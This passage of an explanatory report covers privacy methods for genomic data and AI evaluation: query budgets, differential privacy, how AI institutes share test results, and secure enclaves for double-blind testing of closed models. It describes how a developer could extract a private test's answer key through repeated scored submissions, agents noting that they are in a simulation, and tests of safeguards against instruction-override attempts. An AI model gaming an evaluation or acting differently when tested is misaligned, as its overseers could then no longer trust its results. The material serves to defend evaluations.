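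Query limits work better when they depend on how much each answer reveals. *The Portuguese Beacon* (Oliveira, Sant’Ana and colleagues, 2026) describes the first live Beacon to use such a limit, which Raisaro and colleagues had proposed. Each user has a separate budget for each person in the database. A "yes" uses up some of the user's budget for everyone who has the variant, and rarer variants use up more. When a question would use more than the remaining budget for a person, the system leaves that person out of the answer.

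The budget starts at −log(p), where p is the smallest chance of a coincidence that the operator will let a user reach. A "yes" uses −log(1 − (1 − f)^2N) of it, where f is the variant's frequency and N is the number of people. With p set at 0.1, the budget is 2.30. A question about the rare variant in the example above uses 1.71, which leaves 0.59. A second such question would exceed the budget, so the attacker would never get five useful answers. A question about a variant with a frequency of 1 per cent uses almost none of the budget.

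This protection also limits honest researchers, especially in small databases. In simulations with 2,504 people, they could ask about an average of only 1.7 random variants before the system started hiding someone, and 30 per cent got a false "no" to their first question. With 100,000 people, they could ask about 32.

The budget also assumes that users don't cooperate. Oliveira and colleagues calculated that five people who knew p could defeat the system even with p at 0.5, so the team keeps p secret. The system also requires users to log in, which makes it harder for one person to pose as several. The team argues that answers given under the budget count as anonymous under the GDPR, but a regulator might not accept a guarantee that depends partly on p staying secret.

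Access tiers exempt trusted users from these limits. In the Portuguese system, an anonymous visitor sees only public datasets, a logged-in user gets yes-or-no answers under the budget, and a researcher approved by a committee gets full access. Anyone with full access could still attack the dataset, so protection at that tier comes from the data use agreement and the audit trail.

### Noise and privacy budgets

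Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn, whatever else they know. The data holder adds random noise to each answer, so that the answer would be almost as likely if any one person were missing from the data. Formally, a system K is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and any set of outputs S,

P[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[K(D₂) ∈ S].

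The number ε, called the privacy budget, sets how strong the privacy guarantee is. At ε = 0.1, one person's presence in the data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 1.1. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000. Budgets add up, so ten answers at ε = 0.1 each use a total of 1.

Genomic data use up a privacy budget quickly because there are so many variants. Venkatesaramani, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling tradeoffs in privacy and utility in genomic data Beacons*, worked with 400 people and 1.3 million variants. To publish every frequency with ε = 1, they would have had to add noise of about 3,300 to values between 0 and 1. To keep the frequencies useful, they needed an ε of around 100,000 or more, which makes the formal guarantee meaningless. So they hid some variants and altered others, choosing the ones that protected the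 most people for the least loss of usefulness. This worked well against the attacks they modelled, but it guarantees nothing against other attacks.

The same problem affects federated learning, in which each site trains a model on its own data and sends out the model. In 2025 NIST invited the public to attack such models. One task used dog genomes as a stand-in for human ones, but in the main task the models predicted the colour of soybean seed coats from the plants' gene variants. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) describes the most successful attack on the soybean models with little or no added noise. The central server colludes with one of the four sites and tries to tell which site, if any, trained on each of 73 plants.

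| Noise | Plants placed correctly | Accuracy of a model trained under more realistic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | About 93% |
| Low (ε = 200) | 38% | 80–85% |
| High (ε = 10) | 25%, no better than guessing | 16–47% |

At ε = 200 the formal guarantee is meaningless, but the noise still made the attack much less accurate. At ε = 10 the noise stopped the attack but also ruined the model. Neither setting would suit a hospital. The experiment probably exaggerates the risk, because each site had very few plants, over 125,000 variants and a training schedule that made the models more likely to memorise their data. Sites with thousands of patients would find it easier to balance privacy and accuracy.

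The level of noise alone does not show how safe a release is. In *Quantifying Membership Inference Risks in Genomic Data Sharing*, Ghasemian, Gerido and Ayday (2026) found that an attack's success depended more on how much a study's participants differed genetically from people in public databases than on the noise. They propose that data holders estimate this risk for each dataset before releasing anything. Holders would have to repeat the estimate as public databases grow. Such methods are still rarely used in practice. Tangaro and colleagues attribute this to the extra computing required and the difficulty of adding the methods to existing systems.

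### Scores from a private test set

An evaluator's score is also an answer computed from secret data. Suppose a developer submits answers to a private test of 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and the evaluator returns a score of 63. The developer changes its answer to question 17 from B to C, submits again and gets 64, so it knows that C is correct. A score of 62 would have shown that B was correct. An unchanged score would have left A and D, and one more submission could show which was correct. Repeating this for every question would reveal the whole answer key in at most 201 submissions.

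The developer needs to see the questions to do this, but it may already have them if the evaluator sent them through the developer's ordinary interface. Extracting the key this way would be deliberate cheating. A more likely problem is that a developer tries 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score, which it can do without seeing the questions. If all 20 are equally good and would get 63 per cent of such questions right in the long run, the best score on a 100-question test will be about 72, through luck alone. The table shows how this gain depends on the size of the test, assuming that the versions make independent mistakes. Versions of one model usually make similar mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

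| Questions in the test | Typical chance error in one score | Gain from keeping the best of 20 equal versions | Typical noise needed to release ten scores with a total ε of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 points | 9 points | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 2.9 points | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.9 points | 0.14 points |

Here ε limits how much can be learned about each question's answer, rather than about each person's record. With a total ε of 1, a submitter with a 25 per cent chance of guessing an answer could raise that chance to at most 48 per cent. The noise needed for this would make a 100-question test useless but would hardly affect a 1,000-question test.

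Statisticians have studied this problem as adaptive reuse, in which each new submission depends on earlier scores. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses differential privacy to let analysts check their results against the same held-back data many times. Its method releases a noisy figure from the held-back data only when the result on those data differs noticeably from the analyst's own. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for competitions, which is to publish a new score only if it beats the submitter's previous best by a set margin and otherwise to repeat the previous best.

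Without such a rule, even random guesses can produce a high score. Someone could submit 100 sets of random answers to a 100-question yes-or-no test, flip every answer in the sets that scored below 50, and then use the majority answer to each question. The combined answers would score about 79 on that test and about 50 on a new one.

Evidence from ordinary use is more reassuring. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) wrote new versions of two image tests that researchers had reused for years. Scores fell by 3 to 15 percentage points, which the team attributed to slightly harder images, but the models' ranking barely changed. For *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 competitions on the Kaggle platform and found little sign that entrants had fitted their models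 to the test. However, most of these tests had thousands of questions. The results support reusing a large test with honest submitters, but they are much weaker evidence that it is safe to reuse a small test of dangerous abilities that a developer has a commercial reason to pass.

The arithmetic supports strict limits on a small private test, though applying them to AI safety tests is an inference from other fields. An evaluator could allow each developer perhaps three scored submissions, which would limit the gain from luck to about 4 points on 100 questions. It should release only the total score, because a developer who saw separate scores for ten categories could change one answer in each and learn about all ten from a single submission. It should also return the stored result when a developer resubmits the same answers, as the Portuguese Beacon does with repeated questions, so that the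 developer can't average away any noise in the score.

Rounding alone is a weak defence. If the evaluator rounds to the nearest 5, a true score of 62 appears as 60 and a true score of 63 appears as 65. A submitter who finds a set of answers worth 62 can then change other answers one at a time and see which changes raise the reported score to 65. Blum and Hardt's margin is harder to exploit because the score to beat rises after each success, so the submitter must find several more correct answers before seeing another change. A pass-or-fail result reveals even less. The key to a 100-question test with four options per question contains 200 bits of information, and 20 pass-or-fail results can reveal at most 20 of them. But a pass-or-fail result cannot show whether a model's ability is rising towards the danger level.

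Limits also fail if nobody counts submissions across organisations. If the British and Canadian institutes each allow three submissions on a shared test, a developer can make six. The institutes would need a common record of who had submitted what, much as the operators of a Beacon network would need to know that two accounts belong to one person. Unlike genomic data holders, evaluators can retire a test that has leaked too much information and write new questions.

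## What do government AI institutes share with each other now?

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have so far mostly exchanged methods, public test questions and results on models that anyone can download. More sensitive material passes between pairs of governments that trust each other, or between one government and a developer, and the parties publish little about the terms. The British and Canadian institutes both belong to the network, so they could use it to keep a common record of test submissions.

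### The Network and its members

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Thurnherr, participants in the meeting committed to share research findings, results of domestic tests, ways of interpreting tests and technical tools, but only "as appropriate". Each member therefore decides what to share.

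China is the most important country outside the Network. It set up a counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025. India isn't a member either, although it hosted the February 2026 AI summit where the members planned to meet. No Latin American country belongs, and Kenya is the only African member. Other governments can test China's open-weight models without its help, as UK AISI has done, but the Network gives them no regular contact with Chinese testers, who may know of weaknesses in the same models.

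In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and removed "safety" from the Network's name. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and Britain became the Network's coordinator. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) includes promoting innovation and countering "authoritarian influence" among the US government's reasons for taking part through CAISI. Chinese membership seems unlikely while the United States holds that view.

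Members of the International Network published agreed principles in February 2026, including that evaluators should report enough detail for others to repeat a test. They published their first full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July, when they met in Seoul. It is for independent evaluators who use existing tests and let software, often another AI model, grade the answers. It recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. The prompts can differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because an instruction that suits one model may make another perform worse.

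The guidance leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks), the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. The members have thus agreed in writing on the least sensitive part of their work. AISI says further guidance will focus particularly on agents.

### The pilot of 2024

The members have also tested models together. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that they used public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and two software toolkits, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. The institutes knew that some of the questions were too easy to tell good models apart, but their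 aim was to learn how to test together.

All three gave the same model the same school maths problems, yet their scores differed by more than 5 percentage points.

| Institute | Maths problems, first score | Maths problems, after corrections | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

To find the cause, the institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to limits on how much the model could write. After they fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose 6.3 points.

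The gap in reading comprehension had a different cause. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions, while the other two had used basic ones. None of the three scores is wrong, but the British one is closer to what a casual user would get and the American one is closer to what the model can do.

The geneticist in Lisbon needed only two numbers from each country to combine the countries' results. In the pilot, the scores alone would have shown that the institutes disagreed but not why. Duplicating the work also helped, because nobody would have noticed Singapore's error if only one institute had run the test. Thurnherr worries that if institutes share so much that they all adopt one method, they may all make the same mistake.

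### Ten languages

The next exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran the tests on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. A third AI model graded the answers, and people from the participating institutes then graded them again without relying on the model's grades.

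Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against attempts to override instructions. Human graders found one model's answers acceptable 85 per cent of the time and the other's 74 per cent. The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu, 10.6 per cent in Mandarin, 8.9 per cent in Farsi, 8.3 per cent in French, 6.7 per cent in Korean, and 5 per cent or less in each of the other four languages.

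The automated and human graders disagreed most often because a model began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal considerations but then explained what the test would need. The automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning, and the human grader rejected it.

Local law complicated the grading too. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One question was meant to catch a model helping to infringe the copyright in a T. S. Eliot poem, but Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the question could not test for infringement there. A shared set of questions needs notes on where each one applies, much as a genomic dataset needs codes for where researchers may use it.

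### Agents that act

The third exercise, also in 2025, had two parts. In the part Singapore led, agents faced requests to commit fraud and tasks in which they might leak private information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not send real money. One of the two agents ran on a closed model and the other on an open-weight model.

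The agents behaved safely much less often than the chat models had. The closed model passed an average of 46 per cent of the tasks and the open one 23 per cent, though the tests differed from those given to the chat models, so the results are only roughly comparable. Some failures had nothing to do with safety, since in English the agents could not carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. In a few cases an agent remarked that it was in a simulation, which makes its behaviour a weaker guide to how it would act in real use.

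Automated graders did worse here than with chat. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* found that the stronger grader disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one on 23 to 41 per cent, with averages of about 23 and 28 per cent respectively. Some graders passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, whereas people counted this as partial compliance.

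Suppose human graders pass a model on 46 of 100 tasks and the automated grader disagrees with them on 23. If all the disagreements ran in one direction, the automated score would be 23 or 69. Some would cancel out, but the automated graders were more lenient than people in most languages, so their scores would tend to make a model look safer than it is. With 156 tasks, chance typically shifts a pass rate by about 4 points, so the choice of grader can shift it more. Human grades are imperfect too, since the annotators disagreed over cases such as an agent that sent a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

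The British institute led the other part, on hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on two public sets of hacking puzzles, changing one setting at a time. Letting a model produce 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt instead of 2.5 million brought almost no extra successes. The institutes also found faults in the test environment in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

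Even the published accounts of the temperature tests conflict. Seah and colleagues report that Model E did worse when testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, and that Model F was unaffected. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the decline to Model F. One account probably has the labels swapped, but an evaluator choosing settings for either model could not tell from the summary alone which account was right.

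### What changed hands

| Exercise | Models | Who ran the tests | What the institutes gave one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | One open-weight | US, UK, Singapore | Code, output logs, transcripts, scores |
| Languages | Two open-weight | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated parts | Translated prompts, the models' answers, human grades |
| Agents: fraud and leaks | One open-weight, one closed | Singapore; France and Korea tried variations | Tasks, simulated tools, records of each agent's steps, human grades |
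| Agents: hacking | Two open-weight | UK, Australia, EU | Code, transcripts, results |

The exchange of transcripts is the most encouraging part of this record. Institutes in Canada, Kenya and South Korea analysed transcripts of hacking tests that others had run, which is much more than swapping scores. But the material was not very sensitive, since nearly all the questions came from public benchmarks and anyone could download most of the models. None of the three exercises required an institute to share a private test set or a developer's unreleased model.

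A private test can leak through the grader as well as through the model being tested. One of the automated graders in the agent exercise was a closed model, so its developer or a cloud company would have processed every transcript it graded. This did no harm because the tasks were public.

The United States helped lead the pilot but is not listed among the nine participants in either later exercise. It contributed indirectly, because the hacking tests used a version of one benchmark that CAISI had published online. Some members have also continued the work in pairs. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports how the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested agents' handling of sensitive information in 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee. The tests followed up on an observation from the joint exercise that agents can mishandle such information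 even when nobody is attacking them.

### The British–American channel

The closest partnership among the members predates the Network and rests on a memorandum of understanding that the British and American governments signed on 1 April 2024. *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the UK government's summary of the memorandum, says the two institutes intend to develop a shared approach to testing, run at least one joint test on a public model, consider exchanging staff, and share information "across the breadth of their activities". The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* adds that the sharing covers "vital information" about the abilities and risks of AI models.

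The only limit on this sharing in the published summary is that it must comply with national laws and contracts. Contracts matter because developers give institutes early access to models on agreed terms. If Anthropic's terms forbade UK AISI to share its findings, the memorandum would not override those terms. If the terms allowed sharing only with CAISI, UK AISI could not share the findings with the Canadians.

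The summary contains no rule on whether CAISI may pass British findings to another American agency or a third country, and it doesn't mention security standards, deletion or what happens after a leak. UK Biobank's agreement covers all of these and binds the university that signs it. The memorandum lists things the institutes "intend" to do, which is the language of a political commitment, not a legally enforceable contract.

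In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The British and American institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published joint reports on them that November and December. For the Claude report, each institute ran its own tests, so they could combine their findings without necessarily sharing their test questions.

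In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described red-teaming by the US and UK governments. CAISI found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and UK AISI looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Both institutes tested the filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests and answers. The companies gave the testers more access than ordinary customers get, including versions of models with some protections switched off. The companies published general descriptions of this work, without instructions that an attacker could follow.

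In these cases the institutes sent their most sensitive findings to the developer, which could fix the weakness. The companies' accounts do not make clear how much detail the two institutes gave each other. Sending the findings to the developer may be sensible, since a developer needs to know exactly how an attack works to stop it, while another government may need to know only that the weakness exists and whether the developer has fixed it. But it also means the developer is often the only party with findings from both governments.

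### How the channel held up in 2026

The memorandum governs what two institutes tell each other but not what American companies may give to a foreign government, which proved to be its main weakness in 2026. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the American restriction on foreign access to Mythos and Fable that June applied even to foreign employees of American companies and people defending allied countries' networks. The restriction lasted less than three weeks.

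Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before the model's release on 1 September but gave similar American organisations access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cited the Financial Times. Later that month, the White House asked for new models to be held back. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* that this was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

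The October reversal, which The Straits Times reported, lets developers give Britain early access again but does not require them to. UK AISI's early access therefore depends on decisions by both the developer and the American government.

American testing has also become less transparent. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, criticised the White House in August for planning to keep its framework for testing advanced models secret. The White House would not disclose which companies the framework covers, what criteria the testers use or which "trusted partners" can get early access. Cato accepts that the government should keep some details secret, such as those that would help a cyberattacker, but sees no reason to hide the criteria. Without them, a foreign institute that receives an American verdict on a model won't know what the verdict means. This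 is hard to reconcile with the principle, which CAISI and the other members agreed in February, that evaluators should explain their methods.

### Two questions and three tiers

Institutes thus have to decide case by case what to share, and Thurnherr proposed a way to do it in 2025. She wrote for the British and American institutes, which had the most to share because the leading developers were in their countries. For each piece of information, they would ask whether it was proprietary or otherwise sensitive, and whether a leak could help someone misuse AI or help a rival build more capable systems. Broadly, they would share the information if both answers were no, keep it out of the Network if either answer was clearly yes, and weigh unclear cases according to national priorities.

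The answers sort information into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | What institutes have done |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers": share by default | Testing standards, software such as Inspect, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute | Published joint guidance and their toolkits |
| "Gray area": decide each case | Detailed testing methods, early research, forecasts of AI abilities, test results shared after a model's release | Exchanged methods and transcripts, mostly for open-weight models |
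| "High trust": keep out of the Network by default | Results and model access before release, model weights, detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies | Britain and America tested some models together before release |

The tiers match what the institutes do fairly well, but that doesn't show that the institutes followed her proposal. She expected to revise it often, because it assumes that companies cooperate voluntarily and that Britain and America have the best information. The events of September 2026 weakened the second assumption, at least for Britain.

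If the EU, a fellow member of the Network, had asked UK AISI for the transcripts from its April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Thurnherr's scheme would have kept them out of the Network. The transcripts record a closed model's output, so they probably contain proprietary information. They also show how the model carried out simulated attacks, so a leak could help a real attacker. UK AISI might still share them with one trusted ally, and it could probably release the overall scores and the step at which each attack failed. The scheme therefore works best on small pieces of information, and Thurnherr herself recommends splitting up her categories.

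It doesn't settle whether the EU counts as a trusted ally. The Canadian institute's advice, which ISED published, lists the Network's members among the trustworthy parties to whom evaluators could securely send descriptions of jailbreaks. The two proposals differ on whether belonging to the Network is enough evidence that an institute can keep a secret. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each institute had a 2 per cent chance of leaking a file in a given year, two institutes would have about a 4 per cent chance between them, and ten would have about 18 per cent. A genomic data access committee would ask what the applicant wants the data for and how it will protect them. Neither proposal sets out a comparable check for institutes.

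Suppose an institute has a private test made up of harmless reasoning questions. No company owns the test, and a leak would not help anyone build a weapon, so on a narrow reading of Thurnherr's two questions, the institute should share it by default. But each new copy would add to the risk of contamination. The institute could avoid sharing the test by calling it "sensitive", but it would be clearer to add a third question about whether information loses its value when more people see it. Private tests on any subject lose value this way.

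To limit contamination, the Canadian advice suggests that members of the Network could each keep back some test questions and run them on behalf of others. A partner would then receive a score, much as a geneticist receives a result from a federated database. But the institute would still have to put its questions to a closed model without showing them to the model's developer. Singapore has tried out a secure enclave for this, which is hardware that keeps data encrypted even while a computer is processing them.

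## Can a private test be run on a private model without either side seeing the other's secret?

Singapore's institute used the enclave to test Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that Google could not see. Normally, either the developer must hand over the model's weights or the evaluator must send its questions to the developer's computers. An enclave could let both sides keep their secrets, even when they are in different countries.

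### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, use sets to define the problem. P_D is the information the developer wants to keep private, and R_E is the information the evaluator needs from the developer. If the two sets overlap (P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅), the evaluator needs something the developer does not want to give. The problem is mutual if the developer also needs something the evaluator wants to keep private (P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅).

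The developer wants to hide the model's weights, architecture, training methods and safeguard details, while the evaluator wants to hide its questions and often its scoring method. The developer doesn't directly need the questions, but it does need to know that the evaluator is following the agreed rules. The easiest way to check is to watch the test, which reveals the questions to the developer.

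Bucknall and colleagues use the Volkswagen scandal to explain the reason for hiding the scoring method. Some of the company's cars recognised official emissions tests from the steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and the software then changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer would not need to detect a test this way, because it usually knows when an outside test is taking place.

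### How much of the model a test needs

Testing a model with a list of questions requires only black-box access, but other tests require more. An evaluator who can see the model's word probabilities can measure performance precisely without asking each question many times. An evaluator who can see its internal activations can look for abilities that the model does not show in its answers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that would fit the code's wording.

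| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Time is also a form of access in the proposal. UK AISI and the British evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the longest periods in the proposal exceed 20 working days.

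Developers limit access mainly because they fear leaks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts to list seven security risks of giving outsiders access, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the test. An enclave should help with several of these, because the weights stay encrypted and the enclave shuts down when the test ends. It helps much less with jailbreaks, because an evaluator who reads the model's answers can still learn how to get past its safeguards.

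### How an enclave works

A company that rents computers from a cloud provider can encrypt its files on disk and as they travel over the network. But the data are unencrypted in memory while a program works on them, and ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, points out that the provider can read that memory. An enclave protects the data from the provider while the program runs.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. A cloud operator who copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

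Even with encryption, a program inside the enclave could send the questions out, so the evaluator needs to know exactly which software is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software takes a digital fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. This is called measurement. The chip then signs a report of the fingerprints, and this signed report is called an attestation.

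A fingerprint is useful only if somebody knows which software it belongs to. Two builds of the same program often differ slightly, for example because each contains the time it was built. A reproducible build always produces exactly the same file from the same source code, so the evaluator, or someone she trusts, can build the software from the published code and compare its fingerprint with the one in the attestation. If the operator had swapped the software, one honest person could expose it by publishing the mismatch.

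Before sending any questions, the evaluator checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate and that the fingerprints match. She also checks that the report contains a random number she has just supplied, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The report includes a public key that the enclave created when it started, and she uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave.

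Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, usually AMD or Intel, because the lowest layers of software in the chip are closed source. According to Trask and colleagues, the main assumption is that the manufacturer and the cloud operator will not collude against the user. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct.

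### A double-blind evaluation step by step

The enclave described so far protects one customer from a cloud company. A double-blind evaluation has two customers who also want protection from each other. Computer scientists illustrate the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. One millionaire starts an enclave with a short public program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both millionaires check the attestation before sending their numbers.

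The millionaires can read the whole program, but an AI developer may not want to show all its code, because the code that runs a model reveals its architecture. Trask and colleagues address this by breaking the code into small pieces that are not secret. Matrix multiplication is not secret, for example, but the developer wants to hide which matrices its model multiplies and in what order. It can redact those lines if the software proves that they call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can hide parts of her scoring code in the same way.

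Suppose a Canadian institute wants to test an American company's closed model. The process would be as follows.

1. The institute prepares its questions and scoring code, the company prepares the weights and the code that runs them, and both confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
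3. Each side asks the enclave for its attestation and checks it.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a fake version of its secret, such as made-up questions, so that the other can write and try out its code.
5. Each side uploads its real model or questions and its code, with any secret lines blacked out.
6. Each side reads the other's code, checks the proof about the hidden lines and approves the code.
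7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they agreed should have it. Then the enclave shuts down.

The two sides also have to agree on which results each one receives. If the institute gets only a total score, it learns little about the model but cannot check the grading. If it gets every answer, it can grade them itself, though the answers might reveal more than the company wants. If the company gets the scores, the enclave does not stop it from learning about the questions through repeated submissions.

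### The proof of concept in 2024

OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, develops PySyft, the software that manages these steps. In 2024 it tested them with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic, using an enclave on Microsoft's cloud with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU, a chip that runs AI models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a very small test in which GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for AISI's private data. The evaluator could see the model's whole architecture. Since neither side risked a real secret, the pilot could not show whether organisations would trust an enclave with one.

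It did measure how long two organisations need to agree on a computation. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people accounted for about 96 per cent of the time. Participants also found that the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which indicates a secure connection without showing the certificates.

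### The Gemini tests in 2026

Google DeepMind announced the first tests with real secrets on 27 August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Two evaluators took part, one after the other.

| | Proof of concept, 2024 | AVERI's test, 2026 | Singapore's test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, closed | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, closed |
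| Questions | Five rows of a public biology set | Unused prompts from AILuminate | Private prompts on harmful content in Singapore's context |
| Secrets at stake | None | Both sides' | Both sides' |

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies. Its prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. The prompts tested whether the model would help with weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, produce hate speech or encourage self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them, so no outside AI grader saw the material. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see Google's weights,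 and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

Trask and colleagues describe the set-up but give no scores, so their paper is evidence that the procedure can work with real secrets, not evidence about Gemini's safety. The tests were also small in scale, using Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and an enclave with a single H100.

### What the evaluators still took on trust

The Gemini software relied on Google's proprietary methods, and rewriting it with only public components would have taken too much engineering. Evaluators therefore could not inspect all of the code or check it against the approved list. The team told AVERI, which accepted this. Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system, because each build needs private signing keys as well as the public source code.

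Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so Google was the developer, the cloud operator and the verifier. An enclave's security depends on the cloud operator not working against the user, but here the operator was also the company AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from. The arrangement still protects well against accidents, such as a log file ending up in training data, but less well against a developer determined to cheat.

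The partners could reduce this reliance on Google by using another company's cloud and an independent verifier. The 2024 pilot ran on a third party's machines, and in principle any cloud with the right chips would work. But a developer might not want to put its best model on a competitor's computers, even in encrypted form. Using an institute's own computers would raise the same worry about a foreign government.

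Trask and colleagues consider people to be the main bottleneck. They put the computing overhead of an enclave at under 5 per cent, but the partners needed legal agreements and had to review each other's code. An enclave therefore doesn't replace something like a data use agreement, and negotiating such an agreement could take much longer than the 28 minutes of the 2024 call. An enclave also wouldn't have helped when the White House asked American developers to hold back new models from the UK.

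An AI model could perhaps shorten the code review by reading each side's secrets inside the enclave and reporting only whether they break the agreed rules. A discussion of *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* on the online forum LessWrong describes how an auditor could abuse this by building the reviewing model to raise a false alarm whenever the developer uses a particular training technique. Even if the developer disproved the accusation, the auditor would have learned that the developer uses the technique. A commenter suggested using five reviewing models from five countries and releasing only the majority verdict, so that at least three would have to collude to raise a false alarm. This is only an idea, but it would suit a network whose members do not fully trust one another.

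### Weak points in the hardware

Researchers with physical access to a machine have broken its enclaves. In TEE.fail, an attack reported by SecurityWeek, a team from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology put a device between a computer's processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's enclaves. Some of those keys could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's GPUs. The Gemini tests used Intel's technology on machines in Google's possession.

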